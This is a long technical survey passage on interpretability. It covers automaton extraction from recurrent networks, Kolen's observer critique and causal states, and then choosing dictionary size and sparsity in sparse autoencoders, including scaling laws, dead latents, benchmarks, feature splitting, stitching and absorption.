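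Which regular languages a network can recognise reliably depends on the kind of noise. Maass and Orponen proved that for every regular language, some network can recognise it with perfect reliability if the noise is bounded and small enough. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it occasionally moves the hidden state a long way. Any hidden state can then occur on any string, so no region belongs to a single state of the automaton. Maass and Sontag showed that a network with Gaussian noise can't even recognise the language of strings that begin with 0. Casey's bounded noise is a better model of a computer's rounding errors, which were part of his motivation.

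Training can bring a network close to what the theorem describes. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* trained a network to say whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, using every string of up to ten symbols. At first, the network learned a separate hidden state for each string. Around the time the training error reached zero, hidden states began to merge until finitely many were left, and the network then answered correctly on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every possible future output. According to the paper, when two nearby hidden states require the same outputs, moving them together can be the fastest way to reduce the error. Some hidden states for short strings stayed separate even though they were equivalent, but minimisation merges them. This is good evidence that gradient descent can find the groups on its own,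 though the task needs only two states and the training set included every short string.

### When one network gives several automata

The three minimised automata that Omlin and Giles extracted from one network at q = 3, 6 and 8 must accept different languages, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem. All three are consistent with the training set, so they disagree only on strings outside it.

Checking an automaton against short strings can easily miss such disagreements. If two automata with m and n states accept different languages, they disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. To be sure of finding a difference between two ten-state automata, one would therefore test strings of up to 18 symbols, but the 1,000 shortest strings of 0s and 1s have at most nine.

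Of the three automata, the one from q = 3 matches the grammar, but the network itself may follow none of them. If the network's own language isn't regular, no finite automaton describes it exactly, however finely the analyst divides the grid.

### Kolen's two arguments

Kolen argued in 1993 that researchers were assuming finite-state behaviour instead of discovering it. His first argument uses a network with three state neurons and no input. The network outputs A if the first neuron is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, they all gave B. At step 7, some gave A and others B for the first time. At step 10, they all gave the same output again, this time A, but his plots for steps 17, 25 and 50 show both outputs. By step 50, the states had spread across the whole attractor, the region where the network's hidden states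 end up.

In Kolen's network, hidden states that start close together move apart exponentially fast. This sensitivity to initial conditions is one of the marks of chaos. If an analyst put the 1,000 starting points in one cell, that cell would lead to different outputs for the same input, as if its transitions were random. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

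Smaller cells only delay the problem, as one of his simpler examples shows. A number between 0 and 1 is doubled at every step and its whole part dropped, so that 0.4 becomes 0.8 and then 0.6. The observer records only whether the number is in the lower, middle or upper third. As long as two numbers are in the same third, the distance between them doubles, so they eventually land in different thirds. No two starting numbers are therefore equivalent, so there are infinitely many states. With cells 0.001 wide, numbers at opposite ends of a cell land in different thirds within nine steps. Making the cells ten times narrower adds only three or four steps.

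Casey's theorem doesn't refute this, because it doesn't apply to such networks. If a network tolerates noise of size ε, every point within ε of a hidden state it reaches must give the same future outputs. Kolen's network doesn't meet this condition at ε = 0.01. But the theorem does show that sensitivity alone isn't a problem, since hidden states can spread out by any amount within one region, provided they never cross into a region with different future outputs.

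The evidence is mixed on which kind of network results from training. In Tiňo and colleagues' experiments, the hidden states moved closer together, the opposite of what happened in Kolen's network. When a repeated symbol kept the machine in one state, the hidden states in the matching region converged to a single point, and when it took the machine through a cycle of five states, they settled into a cycle of five points. But these networks had learned small machines very well. In the networks that Zeng and colleagues trained, the clusters merged on long strings in 14 of 15 cases. This drift violates Casey's conditions even if it isn't chaotic.

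Kolen's second argument is about the observer and uses the example of a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, the observer writes l if the dot is to the left of a line and r if it is to the right. Each turn of the wheel gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. A wheel with a fixed speed produces up to three of these "sentences": $r^n l^n$, $r^n l^{n+1}$ and $r^{n+1} l^n$, where $r^n$ stands for n r's in a row.

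Together, the sentences from wheels of every speed form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because the automaton would need a separate state for every possible number of r's. Nine l's complete a sentence after nine r's, for example, but not after five. The language is context-free, one level above the regular languages in Noam Chomsky's hierarchy, and recognising it takes a machine with a stack for memory. If the observer divides the same wheels into three regions instead of two, each sentence has three runs of nearly equal length, and the language is context-sensitive, which is one level higher still.

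Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, developed this into what they called the observers' paradox. They argued that neither the number of states a system seems to have nor the class of language it seems to produce is an objective property of the system. The number of states is easier to change than the language class. A rock never changes state when described as a single object, but it passes through a vast number of states when described atom by atom.

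One objection to the wheel example is that a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of sentence (or seven with three regions), and a finite automaton can recognise any finite set of sentences. The higher classes appear only when the observer combines the sentences from wheels of every speed. Kolen and Pollack anticipated this objection and described a single deterministic system whose rotation speed drifts chaotically, so that it produces the same two languages by itself.

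A better reply, at least for automaton extraction, is that the symbols exist before the analyst draws a grid. The observer of the wheel creates both the alphabet and the sentences by drawing lines, whereas in Omlin and Giles's experiments the symbols are the network's inputs and the task defines acceptance as an output above 0.5. Changing q affects neither. Under Casey's assumptions, the language is therefore fixed before the analyst chooses a partition, and every fine enough grid will recover it.

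But the argument does apply to the choice of output threshold. The networks' outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so counting everything above 0 as acceptance would give a one-state automaton for every network. More reasonable thresholds, such as 0.4 and 0.6, might also give different automata. Tiňo and colleagues count outputs below 0.1 as 0, those above 0.9 as 1, and those in between as "don't know". If a network never gives an output in the middle range, all thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 lead to the same language.

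Kolen made an exception for engineering. If a researcher uses a recurrent network only to obtain a finite automaton and then discards the network, the network's dynamics may not matter. He compared this to linear programming methods that move through the interior of a region to reach a solution at one of its corners. By this standard, Omlin and Giles's near-perfect automata are a success even where they behave differently from the networks they came from. But Kolen pointed out that tractable algorithms for learning regular languages already existed, so it wasn't obvious why an engineer would use a network. He was also unimpressed by Zeng and colleagues' network that rounds its own hidden states. In his view, the states cluster only because the network rounds them.

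### Testing whether the language is regular

In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) tested Kolen's worry experimentally. They checked whether a network's behaviour matches any finite automaton at all, rather than looking for the one that fits it best.

Blair and Pollack's procedure derives the partition from the network's behavior. It starts with two cells, one for the reachable hidden states that accept and one for those that reject. It then splits any cell whose members go to different cells on the same symbol, and repeats this with the new cells. After the first round of splitting, two hidden states share a cell only if they both accept or both reject, now and after any one symbol. After the second round, they must also agree after any two symbols, and so on. If a round produces no new cells, the result is a deterministic automaton, which Blair and Pollack prove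 matches the network exactly. If the network's language isn't regular, the splitting never ends.

One of their networks had learned the strings without three consecutive 0s, and the procedure found the four states in order:

1. The first division separates the rejecting hidden states (state D) from the accepting ones.
2. Some accepting hidden states become rejecting after one more 0. These split off as state C, two 0s in a row.
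3. Of the remaining hidden states, some move into C on a 0. These are state B, and the rest are state A.

No further splits were necessary.

A computer can't handle arbitrary regions of a continuous space. Blair and Pollack's networks had two state neurons, so they replaced the space with a lattice of 200 × 200 points, and then one of 500 × 500, and moved every hidden state to the nearest point. The resolution is the same sort of choice as q, but they used it differently. The network has finitely many states on any lattice, so the splitting must stop even if the language isn't regular. They therefore compared the size of the largest automaton at the two resolutions, and took the language to be regular if the size stayed the same and not regular if it grew a great deal.

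They trained networks on the seven Tomita languages, with only 15 to 24 example strings for each. The table gives the number of states in the largest automaton:

| Language | 200 × 200 | 500 × 500 | Minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, after 200 passes through the data | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after 400 passes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
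| 6, after 200 passes | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after 600 passes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Every network in the table classified its training strings correctly, but the networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 hadn't become regular after 10,000 passes. Blair and Pollack conclude that what is simple for a network differs from what is simple in automata theory. With so few examples, a small network can fit the data more easily with a non-regular language than with the minimal regular one. They suggest that more comprehensive training sets might prevent this, which fits the later result on odd and even numbers of 1s.

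Language 4 consists of the strings without three consecutive 0s. After 371 passes, its network had learned the training strings, but the largest automaton on the finer lattice had 2,564 states. After one more pass, it had four. That pass moved the weights by a total distance of only 0.004, which shifts the next hidden state and the output boundary by less than 0.01 altogether, so the earlier network behaves like the later one with a little noise. If the later network could have tolerated noise of 0.01, both would have accepted the same language. They did not, so the later network was regular but not yet robust in Casey's sense, at least at that level of noise.

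The result for language 5 is harder to interpret. Its largest automaton shrank from 21 states to seven at the higher resolution, which Blair and Pollack took as a sign that the language is regular but that only a high resolution reveals it. That is plausible, but the two resolutions gave different answers, so they don't show that a third would give seven again. If seven is right, the network learned a different language from Tomita's, whose minimal automaton has four states. The network's hidden states also formed no obvious clusters, so a method that relies on clusters might have struggled with it.

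Blair and Pollack stress that their test gives strong empirical evidence, not a formal proof. Every network on a real computer is also, in a sense, a finite-state machine, because the computer stores each activation with a limited number of digits. A "non-regular" network is one whose idealised version, with unlimited precision, isn't regular. In practice, the test detects whether the extracted states depend on how precisely the analyst tracks the hidden state. They did for languages 2, 3, 5 and 7. For languages 4 and 6, they stopped depending on it once the networks had trained for longer.

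### Causal states

Blair and Pollack note that their procedure amounts to a method that James Crutchfield and Karl Young had developed for modeling physical systems from crude measurements, such as whether the system is to the left or right of a boundary at each moment. These measurements produce a sequence of symbols without verdicts, so Crutchfield and Young put two pasts in the same causal state if each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. The causal states and the transitions between them make up an epsilon-machine.

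This extends the Myhill–Nerode idea from yes-or-no answers to probabilities. A fair coin has one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. A random sequence that never contains two 1s in a row has two, depending on whether the last symbol was a 1. For Kolen's network, an analyst who sees only A and B can give each output a probability instead of assuming that a cell has a single successor. The resulting model isn't always small. Kolen and Pollack report a proof by Crutchfield and Young that even some simple systems need infinitely many states when tuned to a critical point.

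Shalizi and Crutchfield (2008), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the epsilon-machine is the smallest model that predicts as accurately as possible, and that it is unique. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) therefore calls it a natural canonical model, and *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* proposes causal states to resolve the ambiguity over which states to use. Causal states do resolve it once the symbols are fixed, but someone still has to decide what to measure.

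The doubling example shows how much the choice of partition can matter. The starting point is a random number between 0 and 1. An observer who records only which half the number is in sees a sequence of fair coin flips, which has one causal state. An observer who records thirds finds three causal states, because each third leads to a different pair of thirds. An observer who records quarters finds two, because the first and third quarters lead to the lower half and the second and fourth lead to the upper half.

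## How is the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary chosen?

Researchers mostly fix a compute budget and look for the dictionary size that makes the best use of it, though some pick a size that suits a particular task. Omlin and Giles could stop raising q at the first consistent automaton, but SAE training has no such stopping point, because a larger dictionary almost always reconstructs the activations better.

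### Training a range of sizes

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents (256 per neuron) on their 512-neuron layer. They looked for a single measure of dictionary quality, like the test loss used in most machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they read the text on which individual latents fired, checked how many latents fired at all and on what share of tokens, and tracked the reconstruction loss.

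These criteria don't point to one size. Reconstruction loss favours the largest dictionary, but a person can inspect only a small part of a large one. Bricken and colleagues did most of their detailed analysis on a single dictionary of 4,096 latents, which they called a modest size. That was enough to show that an SAE can find interpretable latents in a small model. They also found that more training data made the latents seem sharper, and they settled on 8 billion activation vectors. A larger dictionary and a longer training run both take more computing time, so someone with a fixed amount of it has to trade one for the other.

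### Scaling laws

Templeton and colleagues made this trade-off using scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many small training runs and then extended to predict the best settings for a large one. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. For each compute budget, they looked for the combination of latents and steps with the lowest loss. That loss fell approximately as a power law as the budget grew. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also rose as power laws, with the number of latents rising somewhat faster. With four times the budget, the best settings would therefore have somewhat more than twice as many latents and somewhat less than twice as many steps.

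The scaling analysis set the number of training steps for the largest of the three dictionaries. All three SAEs account for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The loss in this procedure is the training loss given earlier, with λ fixed at 5. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents. But they had little confidence that this loss was the best proxy for interpretability, and thought that another λ or another loss might work better.

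Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted similar curves for TopK SAEs trained on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 18% of the reconstruction error above a fixed floor. But they called choosing a size from such curves arguably unprincipled. It makes sense to choose a language model's size by how well it predicts, because people use its predictions. People use an SAE for its latents and don't need its reconstructions, since they already have the original activations.

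They also pointed out that comparing dictionaries of different sizes by reconstruction error is unfair, because a larger dictionary can pass on more information with the same number of active latents. For example, specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 106 more bits with 100,000 latents than with 10,000. Those extra bits can lower the error whether or not the latents correspond to anything in the network.

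Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs until they stopped improving, however much compute that took. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, so doubling the dictionary required only 57% more tokens. Templeton and colleagues had expected a steeper increase, reasoning that if an SAE must see a feature a fixed number of times to learn it, the data required should grow in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues agreed that their trend must break down eventually, since each latent would otherwise have almost no data to learn from as dictionaries grew.

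### Dead latents

A large dictionary doesn't necessarily use all its latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The number of live latents follows from the shares they reported:

| Dictionary size | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.55 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

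The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. One possible explanation is that few features in Claude 3 Sonnet remained to be found. If so, an analyst could enlarge the dictionary until the extra latents stopped firing, then count the live ones to get the number of features.

The evidence from GPT-4 makes this unlikely. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They then started each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With these changes, only 7% of the latents in a dictionary of 16 million were dead. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 34 million. The two dictionaries describe different language models, so the counts aren't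 directly comparable, but the share of dead latents clearly depends heavily on how researchers train the SAE. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce it.

The count also depends on the size of the sample. A latent that fires on one token in 100 million has about a 10% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. The test would usually count it as dead even if it reliably responded to something rare.

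### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts had their own latents. They gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

Larger dictionaries covered more concepts, but even the largest was incomplete. The model could name every London borough when asked, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.

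Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each of three dictionaries, they found the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent. This frequency was about once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest, always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

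Templeton and colleagues speculated that this may be connected to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with N live latents covers roughly the N most common concepts, the rarest of them will have a frequency proportional to 1/N. Extending the pattern, they estimated that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

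The measurements have some weaknesses. Templeton and colleagues counted occurrences of a concept by searching for its name with a space on either side, so the count for "lead" the metal included "lead" the verb. They also trained the SAEs on text similar to the language model's training text, so it is hard to tell whether a rare concept lacks a latent because the model represents it poorly or because the SAE was trained on few examples of it.

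A dictionary that lacks a latent for a concept can still represent it through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together are enough to identify New York City. A larger dictionary might have a latent for the city itself, so whether New York City counts as one unit or a combination of two can depend on the size the analyst chose.

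### Why this gives a budget and not a count

A scaling law gives the dictionary size to use for a given amount of computing. Two laboratories with different budgets would get different sizes for the same network, even if both followed the procedure correctly. Researchers choose the size of language models in the same way, and they don't treat that size as a measurement of how many parameters English requires.

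The relation between frequency and dictionary size could in principle have revealed a true number of features. If Claude 3 Sonnet had exactly 5 million, a dictionary with 12 million live latents should have had room for all of them, including the rare ones, and the pattern seen in the smaller dictionaries should have broken down in the largest. The pattern held, at least for the four categories tested. If a complete set of features exists, it probably has more than 12 million members, but the results are equally consistent with there being no complete set.

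A minimum in the reconstruction error wouldn't determine the right dictionary size either. Gao and colleagues included in their fitted curves an error that remains however large the dictionary gets, and suggested that it might come from unstructured noise in the activations. But they also described how the error would disappear in an infinitely large dictionary, where some latent would point in exactly the direction of any given activation vector. Each vector could then be reconstructed perfectly with one active latent, and the dictionary would reveal no structure in the network.

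The dictionary size needed depends partly on the network. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of active latents at 32 and trained SAEs on increasingly large models from the GPT-4 family, the SAEs for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. The analyst still has to decide what error is acceptable.

### Why the size depends on the sparsity

The number of latents needed for a given error also depends on how many may be active at once. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error in terms of both numbers, n and k:

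$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

For GPT-4 they found α = −0.50, β<sub>k</sub> = 0.26, β<sub>n</sub> = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The error is on a scale where 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation vector. The formula gives these values:

| Active latents (k) | Error with 10,000 latents | Error with 100,000 latents |
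|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

A tenfold larger dictionary lowers the error by about 20% with 32 active latents and by about 24% with 128. According to the same formula, 10,000 latents with 128 active reconstruct GPT-4's activations as well as about 49,000 latents with 32 active. An analyst can therefore reach the same error with dictionaries of very different sizes.

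Most researchers have treated the number of active latents (L0) as a free choice, with fewer making the description simpler and more making it more accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that some values of L0 are incorrect. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 18 it still learned many of them, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features that tend to occur together.

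A simplified example shows why mixing reduces error. Suppose half of all inputs mention Paris. France comes up in 60% of those inputs and in 20% of the rest. The SAE has a latent for Paris, but its sparsity limit leaves no room for a France latent. If the Paris latent represents Paris alone, the SAE minimizes its error on France by always predicting the average strength, 0.4, which gives a mean squared error of 0.24. If it instead predicts 0.2 by default and adds 0.4 of the France direction whenever the Paris latent fires, the error falls to 0.20. The latent now represents Paris plus some France. If France were rarer in texts about Paris than elsewhere, the latent would include a negative amount of France.

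Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that this effect was large. With L0 at 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE they built from the correct features. Even when they started an SAE at the correct features, training with a slightly low L0 moved it away from those features. They proved that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error in this situation. An analyst who compares dictionaries by reconstruction error at a low L0 could therefore reject the correct one. Using a scaling law to choose a larger dictionary wouldn't fix this.

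Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two real models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The SAEs did best at an L0 of around 200 on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks, in which a simple classifier has to recognise a property of the text from a few latents. Below about the same L0, the latents' directions quickly became more similar to one another, as expected if the latents were mixing features. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most of them are too sparse.

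The figure of 200 isn't very precise. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity between latents was close to its minimum over a wide range of L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. At L0 = 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed, which suggests that no single L0 suits every latent.

The correct L0 also depends on what the dictionary contains. In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, the correct L0 is two for the six-latent dictionary and one for the nine-latent dictionary, although both dictionaries describe a blue square correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoided this difficulty in their artificial tests because they had chosen the features in advance. For a real network, the analyst has to choose the dictionary's size and the sparsity together.

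### What benchmarks can decide

Because the training loss is only a proxy, researchers also compare SAEs on other tests. Gao and colleagues checked whether single latents matched known properties in 61 classification tasks, whether simple word patterns explained when latents fired, and whether switching off one latent changed only a few of the model's predictions. They also replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, and GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all these tests, so the tests don't give a size at which to stop.

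*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026, ICML) examined SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. One of these tests, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures how well switching off certain latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. When Chanin used activations built from 16,384 known features, a dictionary of perfectly correct features scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 SAEs Chanin had trained. With some settings, an SAE's scores on this test and on Targeted Probe Perturbation fell the longer it trained. Chanin advises researchers not to use either test.

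The other tests did better but often couldn't tell similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that could be confidently distinguished from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant ranked first for each seed, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have picked a winner largely by luck. Chanin found that the most reliable test was a version of the classification benchmark described above, which uses 113 datasets, but variants of the same design were hard to tell apart even with that test.

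These comparisons varied the design and sparsity of the SAEs, not the size of the dictionary. A sixteenfold difference in size may be much easier to detect than the small changes Chanin made. But an analyst choosing between, say, 30,000 and 40,000 latents has little reason to trust a slightly better score on one of these benchmarks.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers now choose the size for a particular task. The 2025 study of reasoning mentioned earlier used dictionaries of at most 50 latents, which were not intended for finding features as specific as London boroughs and would be useless for it.

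Others train SAEs for general use and release them, so most people who study the latents never choose a dictionary size themselves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents at three places in each of its 28 layers, with L0 at 80 and at 160, for a total of 336 SAEs. A group that covers every layer has to divide its budget among many dictionaries, which is one reason these are so much smaller than the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

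The larger dictionaries weren't always better. For attention-layer outputs, replacing the activations with their reconstructions gave less stable results with 65,000 latents than with 16,000 at the same L0. He and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary may have split stable features into less consistent pieces.

How much an incomplete dictionary matters depends on its purpose. Having latents for only 60% of the boroughs is a serious shortcoming if the aim is a full inventory of the model's features, but may not matter to someone who wants to detect deception. Two of the main interpretability teams have moved away from seeking a full inventory. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability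 team priorities update* that the Anthropic team behind the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had historically focused primarily on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. By December 2026, its priorities had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Some newer methods don't require choosing a dictionary size. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary text and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the network's own neurons, whose number the network's designers had already fixed. The neurons they selected generally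 detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

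## What happens to the features when the dictionary grows?

A larger dictionary can differ from a smaller one in four ways. A broad latent may split into several narrower ones. New latents may appear for things the smaller dictionary missed. One latent may combine several that often fired together (composition). A broad latent may also remain but stop firing on some of the inputs it should cover, because a narrower latent that includes its direction fires there instead (absorption).

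Extra cells did little harm in automaton extraction because minimisation merged the states that behaved alike. SAEs have no such step, so the analyst has to work out which latents in the larger dictionary are new and which are old ones in another form.

### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues noticed feature splitting when they compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three, which together covered about the same text. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary readable characters (ASCII). Bricken and colleagues worked out what the third did after noticing that it responded strongly to ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. The 16,384-latent dictionary had many more base64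 latents.

When a latent splits, the resulting latents can differ in what they predict as well as in when they fire. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the largest of the three, a latent for "the" in machine-learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while one for abstract algebra and topology did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Another dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Latents merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so they don't form a tree.

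Latents split because splitting can lower the training loss. A latent always adds the same direction to the reconstruction, only at different strengths, so a single base64 latent has to use the same direction for letters and digits. Two latents can each have a direction that fits better. If only one of them fires on any given token, the extra latent lowers the error without increasing the number of latents active on that token.

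This changes when several narrow features are present at once. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analysed artificial data in which k related features, such as apple, banana and pear, are active together. The SAE pays a penalty λ for each active latent, and α measures how far each feature departs from the direction they all share. Separate latents cost kλ and leave no error. A single "fruit" latent costs only λ but leaves an error of kα². The single latent is therefore cheaper when

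$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{k}{k-1}$$

With two features the boundary is 2α², and it falls towards α² as k grows. With k = 1 no penalty is high enough, so features that never occur together are the best candidates for splitting. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. (They call the merger into one latent "absorption", which isn't the usual meaning of the word.)

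### What the smaller dictionary missed

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to distinguish new latents in a larger SAE from those that represent the smaller SAE's information in another form. They take a latent from the larger SAE and add its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent has supplied missing information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the stitched SAE counts it twice.

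Leask and colleagues applied this to their eight GPT-2 SAEs. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too much computation, so they first sorted the latents by direction. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to the closest latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The rest were "reconstruction latents", which describe something the smaller SAE already covered.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 latents of the smallest. An earlier account of the work, by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the effect of adding each latent on its own:

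| Latents in the 1,536-latent SAE | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 657 novel latents | 628 | 29 |
| 879 reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher where the "make sure" latent fires than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher, so the smaller SAE handles this phrase worse. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%.

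Reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so Leask and colleagues swapped them for similar latents in the smaller SAE. They linked every pair of latents, one from each SAE, whose similarity was above the threshold, and swapped each linked group as a whole. Adding novel latents increased the number active on an average input, while swapping usually reduced it. By alternating the two steps, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, and both steps reduced the error on average. Some of a larger dictionary's latents therefore capture information that the smaller one missed, while others represent information it already captured, but with fewer latents active.

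Bussmann and Leask combined several SAEs into a "stitched" SAE, keeping only the first kind of latent, those without a close match, and retrained the directions. With about 40,000 latents, it had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But stitched SAEs also keep many more latents active at a time, which alone lowers the error. One with 10,485 latents had about 110 active, compared with about 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the other 58,000 latents were redundant.

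The number 657 depends on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. The threshold correctly predicts whether adding a latent raises or lowers the error for 1,226 of the 1,536 latents, or 80%. Almost all the novel latents lowered the error, but so did nearly a third of the reconstruction latents. Counting every latent that lowers the error as new would give 909 new latents instead of 657. Leask and colleagues used a lower threshold for Gemma 2 2B because the effect changed sign at about 0.4 in that model.

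The effect on the error isn't a perfect test of novelty either. Leask and colleagues note that the usual sparsity penalty makes an SAE underestimate activations. Adding a near-copy of an existing latent could partly correct this, which may be why so many reconstruction latents helped. Still, it would be hard to explain all 628 helpful novel latents this way, so there is fairly strong evidence that the smallest SAE is incomplete.

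### Several latents combine into one

Some reconstruction latents closely matched more than one latent in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues take this as a sign of composition, as when one latent for "blue square" replaces separate latents for "blue" and "square".

An SAE with a spare latent can lower its sparsity penalty by using that latent to represent two features together on inputs where both occur. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the pair with a total activation of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between the two directions does it with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The features don't have to be related, as long as both are common enough to coincide often.

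Composition also makes the 0.7 threshold harder to interpret. A direction halfway between two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.707 with each, so it only just counts as a reconstruction latent. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.577 with each and would count as novel, even if the smaller SAE had latents for all three. Some of the 657 could be such mixtures.

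The latents of a small SAE can also mix features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges features that tend to occur together, and that the merging is worse in narrower SAEs. They trace this to the reconstruction error, not to the sparsity penalty. Enlarging the dictionary can therefore separate some features that a small one had merged while combining others that the small one had kept apart.

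### A broad latent develops gaps

Splitting is more of a problem when the broad latent survives only in part alongside the narrow ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that this often happens. Their main example is a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but doesn't fire on the word "short".

The cause is a hierarchy, in which a narrow feature (the child) occurs only when a broad one (the parent) does. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Call the parent's direction **p** and the child's direction **c**, both of length 1 and perpendicular. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with a parameter δ between 0 and 1:

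| | Direction the encoder looks for | Direction the decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | **p** − δ**c** | **p** |
| Child latent | **c** | **c** + δ**p** |

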